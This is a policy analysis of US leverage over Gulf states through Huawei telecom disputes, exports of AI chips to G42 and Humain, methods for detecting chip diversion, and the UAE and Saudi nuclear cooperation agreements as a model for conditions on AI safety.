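Ordinary incentives explain most of what the Gulf governments did. Germany and the UAE have little in common politically, but both received the same threat about intelligence and kept Huawei in their radio networks. Each also offered a limit that required little change. Germany promised to remove Huawei from core networks that were already nearly clear of it, and the UAE promised to keep Huawei away from its armed forces. Democracy doesn't explain the wider pattern either, since Switzerland, South Africa and the Philippines are in the full-use group, while operators in Vietnam, a one-party state, avoided Huawei.

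Gulf governments have still conceded less than most of Washington's European allies. Britain and Germany both excluded or removed Huawei from the core of their public networks, while e& added Huawei software to its core in 2025. Possible reasons are that Washington needs Gulf bases, China buys Gulf oil, and Gulf rulers face no legislators like those who kept pressing the issue in Britain and Germany. These regional circumstances change what a ruler gains or loses by conceding. A general Gulf reluctance to give up Chinese suppliers would not explain why G42 scrapped its Huawei hardware when it stood to lose access to American technology.

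Germany's plans could change this judgement. If Germany bans Huawei from its base stations while Emirati operators keep adding Huawei software, the Gulf states will look less like other American partners, and the case for a regional explanation will be stronger.

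## Whether chips give the supplier more leverage than telecom did

American companies make the best AI chips, but they don't make the best 5G equipment. If that changes Gulf buyers' incentives enough, the telecom record could be a poor guide to how they will behave.

### What Huawei can offer instead

In mid-2025 Huawei offered the Ascend 910B, an older AI processor, to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in quantities in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It also offered remote use of the CloudMatrix 384, a system built from the better 910C chips, which it had too few of to export. A Gulf government that accepted remote use would have been running its AI on machines in China.

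The Emiratis, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed no interest in Huawei's Ascend chips. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one person described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency, as advanced. No sale to either country has become public, and as late as August 2026 nobody had confirmed an Ascend export to any country, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2019, by contrast, Etisalat could order masts, core and transport network from Huawei in one deal.

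Huawei has not said how many chips it will export in 2026, but it has few to spare. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Even Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. The 2025 plan for the UAE envisaged 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. If those matched the average Nvidia chip of 2026, one year's supply would equal nearly two million H100s, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for all its customers.

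Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reached a similar estimate, which TrendForce summarises. He expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips in 2027. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping US export controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but Epoch AI's separate modelling gives almost the same figure for 2026.

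The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. US controls stop the leading South Korean and American memory makers from selling their latest products to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, so a Gulf buyer can't avoid the shortage by choosing another Chinese supplier. Demand in China is also large. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

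Low prices helped Huawei in 5G but help it much less in AI chips. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no authoritative price, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much computing power from Nvidia. The Straits Times reported that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. If Epoch AI's figure doesn't include that increase, the ratio is about 5.4. Huawei does better on memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. At $20,000, the 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as the B300. A Gulf government that only wanted to run existing models might find Huawei acceptable if it could get enough chips.

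Even a weak offer can help a buyer. In the summer of 2026 Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, which Stan equates to a few hundred of Nvidia's best. G42's licence of November 2025 allowed more than a hundred times as much. The State Department still began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). The security terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Egypt got easier ones. But Huawei's bid evidently made American officials hurry, which would make them less likely to hold out for inspections.

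Gulf companies also risk a US penalty if they buy Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department said that using them "anywhere in the world" could break US export rules, because Huawei makes them with American technology. The department dropped those words after Beijing objected, but still warns in its guidance of penalties for unapproved use. That should worry G42, which needs American chips, much more than a company that has never bought any.

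China may also attach conditions. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public, and the Chinese commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Depending on the final list, the controls could cover a custom model like the one MiniMax built for Humain, or the methods for linking Huawei's chips into large clusters.

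Chinese models are a better substitute for their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that cheap, powerful open models from China give Gulf states AI without geopolitical entanglements, and that a US strategy centred on chips may not counter them effectively. This is probably right about models, but they need chips to run on, so a free Chinese model makes American chips more useful to a Gulf buyer.

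Other Chinese technology is common in the Gulf, but most of the deals are small. Lee cites dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and the two states since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent announced investments at a Riyadh technology conference this year.

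### Replacement, support and who runs the sites

AI chips last only three to five years, and *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls the threat of refusing future licences Washington's strongest tool. The strength of that threat depends on the age of the buyer's chips. If a company owns 40,000 chips of evenly spread ages and each lasts four years, it has to replace 10,000 a year, so it would lose a quarter of its capacity within a year of a refusal. A company whose 40,000 chips all arrived last month would lose almost none for the first three years. G42 and Humain are much closer to the second case.

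Buyers cut off from new chips would fall behind before their old ones wore out. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation gives 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one. A buyer stuck with old chips could still serve its customers at home but not keep up with the leading AI companies. The threat of a cutoff should therefore work better on the UAE, which wants to be among the leaders in AI, than on a government with modest plans.

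Emirati and Saudi phone operators rely on Huawei for updates and spare parts, so each year of use made Huawei harder to remove, which worked against Washington. With AI chips, buyers depend on Nvidia, whose software is also far more mature than Huawei's. A company that has built its systems on Nvidia's software would have to adapt them before it could switch suppliers.

The plan to send four fifths of the UAE's chips to sites and projects run by US companies should also help Washington. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favour such arrangements because an American company would be "ultimately on the hook" for diversion or misuse, but they warn that these companies have limited insight into what their customers do with the chips.

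Washington cannot easily get chips back once they have arrived. In principle, a Gulf government could seize several companies' data centres and combine them to train one very large model. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that this would be straightforward. A seizure would probably end American support for the sites, but the chips would still work in the meantime.

Gulf money and electricity give the buyers leverage too, and more American firms are committing themselves there. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August that Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was also due to launch this year. If Washington cut off a Gulf state's chips, those companies would suffer too and would lobby against the decision. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think promises of Gulf investment are often flimsier than they look, since they tend to include projects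 already under way. But a president who has announced hundreds of billions of dollars in investment has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the Gulf states even if much of the money never arrives.

### How outsiders detect diversion

The oldest method is to count the chips. The exporter records each chip's serial number and delivery address, the buyer reports where it installed the chips, and an inspector visits to compare the two. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 350 chips were missing from a site that should hold 35,000, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. If only 35 were missing, it would do so about 26 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the inspector chooses which racks to open and that the buyer can't fill the gaps before the visit. Counting also can't detect remote access, since the chips never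 move.

Trade statistics can show diversion that no inspector saw. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, records the country it ships them to. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The category includes ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally. But Indonesian and Malaysian figures implied an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which the analysts think only AI servers could explain. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

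This method identifies routes but not who is responsible, and it misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Their public data point to Southeast Asia and, they believe, even more to re-exports from the United States, while the Gulf does not stand out.

A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server times the reply. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip in Shanghai would need more than 40 milliseconds. A disconnected chip won't answer, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. A thief who copied the secret key could answer from a different device, and the timing doesn't show who is using the chip.

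The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled chips. There is no public sign that it has become law, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE did not add such a requirement.

When customers use chips remotely, the data centre needs to check who they are and who owns them, compare the names with US blacklists, and watch for unusual use, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks on what could be a large training run. A front company with a clean owner on paper can pass the identity, ownership and blacklist checks, and so can a reseller that rents in bulk and sublets the time. The data centre also has a conflict of interest, because it is checking its own paying customers.

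The November 2026 rule gives these checks more legal force. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The ultimate-parent test covers a Chinese firm that rents through a foreign subsidiary, but not a front company that hides its owner. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use.

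No public case shows anyone diverting AI chips through G42 or Humain. Neither the missile report about G42 nor Senator Warren's warning about smuggling was specifically about AI chips. In November, Commerce cited diversion risk when it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the UAE was not on that list. This is only mildly reassuring about the Gulf, because G42 and Humain had received few chips to divert by then, and chips rented remotely from Abu Dhabi would not appear in trade data.

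### The argument over US leverage

In July 2025, American officials drew opposite conclusions from Huawei's chip offers in the Gulf, according to Advisor Perspectives. Those who backed the U.S. chip deals feared Huawei would win customers with small sales and ship more later, so they wanted to move quickly. Others thought an offer of a few thousand second-rate chips showed that the United States had little to fear and could take its time and insist on stronger security terms.

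A Huawei sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia during the delay would have supported the first group. Washington held back most of the chips until November 2025 and delivered them slowly after that, but no such sale became public. Humain's chief executive promised during the wait never to buy from Huawei. I think the second group has the stronger argument so far, but both buyers still expected American chips and might have behaved differently if Washington had refused them outright.

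Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also thought that US leverage was strong, and probably the strongest it would be for years. They proposed judging how well the US used it by the number of chips, who received them, the security measures and the concessions. They thought that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put a Gulf company on track to build data centres on the scale of the world's leading ones. They wanted recipients to cut Chinese ownership, remove Chinese equipment and report where their chips were. Their list of possible further concessions included limits on Huawei in Gulf 5G networks.

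By those measures, the November 2025 approvals were fairly good. They capped each company well below the threshold and imposed reporting duties. The July 2026 rule looks much worse because it removed G42's cap and required nothing on 5G, although most of the planned chips would still go to American companies. The United States had the leverage that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described and gave up much of it without being forced to.

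A 2025 Lawfare article warned that without follow-through, Washington would give away its leverage "without meaningful returns". It called for a limit on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies as one such return. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Neither government has published a promise to stop such investments.

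The Week doubts that the leverage was ever as strong as it looked, and calls the Gulf's shift to American suppliers fragile because the Chinese infrastructure is still running. Humain's decision to commission a Chinese model after getting American chips fits this view. A Gulf company moving its computing to Chinese hardware would be stronger evidence, but none is known to have done so.

The November rule is the best recent evidence that commercial interests do not always win. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks put loans on hold. Washington was willing to hurt some of the largest US companies to enforce a security condition. The Commerce Department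 may not have been the agency most eager to enforce it, though. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, announced in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

Southeast Asia is not a close parallel to the Gulf, because public trade data suggested large-scale diversion there and Washington was not fighting a war alongside Malaysia or Indonesia. A closer test would be a penalty against a Gulf company, or the lapse of G42's approval in April 2027 if G42 has not met Washington's terms.

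### Chips in the model

| Term | Phone networks | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| O, the buyer's outside option | High: Huawei could supply whole networks cheaply | Low: small offers of weaker chips, none known to have sold in the Gulf |
| L, the loss from punishment | Loss of intelligence or jets, which the UAE was prepared to risk | Loss of future chips, large but delayed |
| d, the chance of detection | Fair for masts, poor for software | Good for large thefts, poor for remote access |
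| r, the chance of punishment | Low | Uncertain, probably lower for the UAE than for Southeast Asia |

The biggest change is in the buyer's outside option, O, which is so much worse for chips that we would expect Gulf companies to accept conditions their phone operators refused. G42 and Humain have accepted such conditions. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, so O should stay low for the rest of the decade for buyers that want the best chips. It will rise sooner for buyers that mainly want to run existing models.

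A low O gets the buyer to accept a condition but does not ensure that the buyer keeps to it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a breach is worth 10 to the buyer, that future chips are worth 60, and that Washington punishes three in ten of the breaches it detects by cutting off those chips. If the chance of detection is 0.8, as it might be for a large shipment missing from a server hall, the expected penalty is 14.4 and the buyer complies. If it is 0.2, as it might be for a Chinese customer behind a front company, the expected penalty is 3.6 and the buyer cheats. In the second case, Washington would have to punish at least 83 per cent of detected breaches to deter the buyer.

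The supplier can raise L without better inspections by delivering chips in instalments, as happened to some extent under the individual licences. Under the July rule, G42 can stockpile chips instead.

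## Conditions about AI safety and the nuclear precedent

The Gulf's nuclear agreements are a closer parallel to an AI safety condition than the Huawei dispute, which was about keeping technology away from China. In 2009 the UAE promised the United States not to make its own nuclear fuel, and international inspectors have checked its programme since.

### What Gulf developers have promised

G42's main promises on AI safety are voluntary. In May 2024 it was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Another was the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body that makes the Falcon models. The signatories promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

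G42 published its safety framework in February 2025. It sets thresholds for capabilities that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and describes safeguards that G42 would add once a model reached a threshold. G42 judges whether a model has reached one. The company signed the Seoul commitments a month after Microsoft announced its investment in G42, so it may have hoped to reassure Washington. But nothing public makes G42's access to chips depend on those commitments, and the July 2026 rule has no safety terms.

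The Microsoft agreement came closer to a real condition. The companies said it bound them to best practices for "responsible" AI, but the only concrete limits made public cover surveillance and sharing.

| Developer | Commitment | Does chip access depend on it? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Seoul commitments and its own framework | No known link | None public |
| G42 | No surveillance with Microsoft's technology | Yes, for what Microsoft supplies | Microsoft, a part-owner |
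| Technology Innovation Institute | Seoul commitments | No known link | None public |
| Humain | No comparable commitment known | – | – |

### What the UAE gave up in 2009

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and weapons use about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing used fuel recovers plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

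American companies cannot export reactors or fuel to a country unless its government has an agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States and the UAE signed one in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing, which senior members of Congress wanted. They signed the new version in May, and it took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

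*Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (U.S. Congress, 2009) bars the UAE from enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel or possessing facilities for either on its territory. No country had previously accepted such an obligation in a US agreement of this kind. The UAE had already announced the policy in a 2008 white paper, so Washington was turning a stated intention into law rather than extracting a new concession.

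The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium covers its whole territory, so a French-built enrichment plant would break it. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that critics had objected that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France. The weakness is the penalty, because Washington can only demand the return of goods supplied under the agreement and the nuclear material made with them.

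If the UAE commits a material breach, the United States can stop cooperating, require those returns at fair market value and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It has to consider whether the breach was deliberate and try to allow time to correct an accidental one. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the main controls continue for as long as any supplied material or equipment remains in the country. The old conditions on G42's chips, by contrast, may have lapsed with its licences.

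The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects the UAE's nuclear programme, and its standard safeguards apply to all of the country's nuclear activities. Before the United States would license any exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places without nuclear material, such as workshops and mines, and investigate signs of undeclared work. If the IAEA ever stopped applying safeguards, the United States could review designs, require records and send its own inspectors.

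### The record since

The Additional Protocol has been in force in the UAE since 20 December 2010, according to the IAEA. A South Korean consortium won the contract to build the UAE's reactors at Barakah in December 2009. Its design used American technology, so Washington had influence over the plant even though an American company did not build it. All four reactors now operate.

The IAEA's best rating is its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The UAE received it for 2024, the third year running (Gulf News, *UAE receives IAEA’s highest recognition for nuclear safeguards*). Only 75 of the 137 states with both the standard safeguards and the Additional Protocol received it that year (Nuclear Engineering International, *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). The rating is much better evidence of compliance than anything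 available for G42's chips, because it comes from an outside body that gathers its own evidence and regularly withholds the rating from other states.

The rating's run from 2022 to 2024 began more than eleven years after the Additional Protocol took effect. An AI inspectorate working at this pace would reach its best-supported judgements only after the buyer had replaced its chips twice.

The UAE's own regulator provides a second set of checks. It carried out 48 safeguards-related inspections and 98 import and export control inspections in 2025, Aletihad (2026) reported. There is no public sign that the UAE has enriched uranium or reprocessed fuel, so Washington has never had to decide whether to punish it for doing so.

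The UAE also gets some support from the IAEA in return for the inspections, whereas a US export officer who counts chips offers a buyer nothing similar. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone damaged an electrical installation at Barakah on 17 May 2026 and that the plant needed diesel backup power. The agency's head visited, and its board held an extraordinary meeting at which members praised the UAE's handling of the attack (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities*, 2026).

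### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington for more than a decade and would not accept the same terms. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. According to *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead* (Squassoni, 2026), the Biden administration was prepared to include some form of enrichment in a deal that also required Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel. The Trump administration dropped the requirements for an enrichment ban and the Additional Protocol, and the two governments announced a signed agreement on 22 July 2026 (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

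| | UAE agreement | Saudi agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible after a two-year joint study and written US agreement, at up to 5 per cent at first |
| Additional Protocol | Required before US exports | Not required |
| Inspections | All nuclear activities, plus undeclared sites | Standard safeguards, plus extra access at "covered sites" |
| Status | In force since December 2009 | Expected to take effect this month |

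The gap in inspections may matter more than the enrichment clause. At sites where the two countries cooperate, the IAEA can inspect at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if it is already there. But the Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, finds no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the kingdom, where a government would be more likely to put a secret enrichment plant. An AI condition would have the same weakness if it let inspectors into one company's approved data centre but not into the rest of the country.

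Richard Nephew reads the agreement more favourably. He notes that the joint study must consider proliferation risk as well as economics, that it also covers the conversion step before enrichment, and that the agreement bars the transfer of restricted design data. He thinks the agreement requires US consent at so many points that Washington effectively has a veto over Saudi projects (Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*). This fairly describes the public text, but a veto only helps if a future administration is willing to use it, and two side letters are secret. Squassoni cites a press report that, if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could seek the technology from other partners after ten years.

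The day after the announcement, President Trump said the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE recognised Israel. He then sent the agreement to Congress without that condition. The White House still insists on it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). AGSI expects the agreement to take effect later in December. Only a resolution with enough votes to override a veto could block it. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and AGSI thinks the new Congress could make the agreement hard to implement.

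The Saudi terms could also weaken the UAE's. The 2009 agreement promises the UAE terms no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises the question of whether the Emiratis will now seek the same relaxation. The clause requires Washington only to disclose the better terms and consult about an amendment, so Washington could refuse to amend the agreement. There is no public sign that the UAE has asked for the change, and its mission to the UN called the Additional Protocol "indispensable" in 2025 (UAE Mission to the UN (2025)).

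### Why the UAE's promise could work

Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment because it needs special machines, changes the uranium in a way that a laboratory can measure, and leaves particles that can be swabbed from surfaces. The IAEA already had inspectors, methods and a legal basis in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington did not have to create an inspectorate or ask the UAE to trust American inspectors.

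The UAE also gave up little by making the promise. Menton (2026) notes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that most countries have concluded that buying enriched uranium costs less than producing it. The UAE had no enrichment plant to close, and the United States undertook to help secure its fuel supply.

Saudi Arabia could buy fuel on the same market and deal with the same inspectors, but it still refused to give up enrichment. Riyadh probably values enrichment more than the fuel because it would narrow the gap with Iran. A good alternative supply therefore persuades only a buyer that does not want the capability for its own sake. American interests also changed. Squassoni puts the value of a handful of reactors at $40 billion to $60 billion, and the administration has promoted the deal as work for American companies. Those sales are uncertain, since no US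 company has sold India a reactor since the two countries' 2008 nuclear agreement. Still, the United States softened its terms for a large sale it badly wanted, as the third prediction from bargaining theory suggests.

An AI safety condition would share only some of the UAE agreement's advantages. The size of a training run can be measured, at least roughly, but not the safety of the finished model. Testers can show that a model will help with a particular attack, but they cannot rule out dangerous abilities they did not test for.

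No AI inspectorate has powers like the IAEA's. Britain's AI Security Institute and a US counterpart in the Commerce Department test models, but they rely mostly on developers' cooperation.

A Gulf government can buy access to other countries' models, as it can buy reactor fuel. Humain commissioned its Arabic model. But Emirati leaders may want to train the most capable models themselves, much as Saudi Arabia wants to enrich uranium. If so, they would probably resist a limit on the size of training runs more than a requirement to report them.

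### A hypothetical condition

Suppose Commerce renews G42's approval in April 2027 on two conditions. G42 must report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before starting it, and must let outside experts test the resulting model before release. Commerce proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold for American developers in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, before the rule was final.

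G42 could cross that threshold with the chips it was allowed to buy in November 2025. If each of the 35,000 chips can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40 per cent of that, together they would do 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

G42 would probably accept the condition. It has already promised publicly to assess dangerous capabilities, so Commerce would be turning the buyer's own policy into an obligation, as the 2009 agreement did. Reporting would be a small burden, but testing would be a larger one because G42 would have to show an unreleased model to outsiders. It would object strongly if the model were for the Emirati armed forces.

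G42 could easily meet the condition or avoid it. Unless the rule counted all the training behind a model, the company could train one to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and later continue as a separate project. It could also adapt someone else's model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For humain-m3, with 428 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens of added Arabic text, that comes to roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the threshold. The condition would not cover the model unless it also counted MiniMax's earlier training.

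Outsiders could probably detect a large undeclared training run if they could see the cluster's records, because such a run leaves a pattern in power use and network traffic. G42's promised monitoring system might show that pattern. Outsiders would have more trouble proving that the model they tested was the one G42 released. A developer could hand over a weaker version, or change the model after the test.

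The condition would most likely fail because it would be hard to enforce. Washington can demand the return of a reactor component, but it cannot recover a model that G42 has copied, and the July rule gives it no right to take back chips. It could refuse new chips, but it has taken no public action over the transfer of G42's Chinese investments to Lunate, even though that transfer concerned competition with China, which Washington cares about more than test procedures. A graduated penalty like the one in the nuclear agreement would help, because officials are more likely to use a modest penalty than to cut off a wartime partner.

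### Proposals and objections

Several researchers have proposed making access to chips conditional on safety rules. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe borrows from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civil nuclear technology in return for peaceful use. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), suggest an international body that would certify countries' AI rules rather than individual companies. Members would not export chips and other inputs to countries without a certificate.

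Both schemes would take years and require governments to agree on the risks. Commerce could act sooner by adding terms to licences or to the list of approved entities, but the United States alone would then write the rules, and a later official could drop them just as quickly. The UAE's nuclear terms have lasted partly because they are in an agreement that both governments signed and Congress reviewed.

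Buyers would object that safety terms interfere with their sovereignty. The UAE made that complaint about the F-35, yet it allows IAEA inspectors to investigate signs of undeclared nuclear work. It may accept inspection more readily from a body in which it has a seat, under rules that many other states have accepted. An international AI inspectorate might therefore meet less resistance than Commerce officials would, but no such body exists.

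The objection that American companies would be exempt is harder to answer. Congress has not passed a law requiring American developers to let outsiders test their models, so Washington would be requiring something of G42 that it does not require of OpenAI. Nuclear rules are unequal too, since the United States enriches uranium and has nuclear weapons. The UAE accepted that, but it also secured a promise of equal treatment with its neighbours. American companies were to run four fifths of the chips planned for the UAE, so a rule for G42 alone would miss most of the country's planned computing power. Applying the rule to every data centre there would fix that, but it would give American companies a reason to train their largest models elsewhere.

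Exporters warn that strict terms drive buyers to China. Supporters of the Saudi nuclear deal made the same argument about Chinese and Russian reactors, though Menton notes that neither country has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology. The threat of buyers switching to China is also weak for chips while Huawei has so few to export, but it is stronger for models. A Gulf company that wanted to avoid reporting its training runs could keep its American chips and adapt a Chinese model, since that model's largest training run would already have taken place in China.
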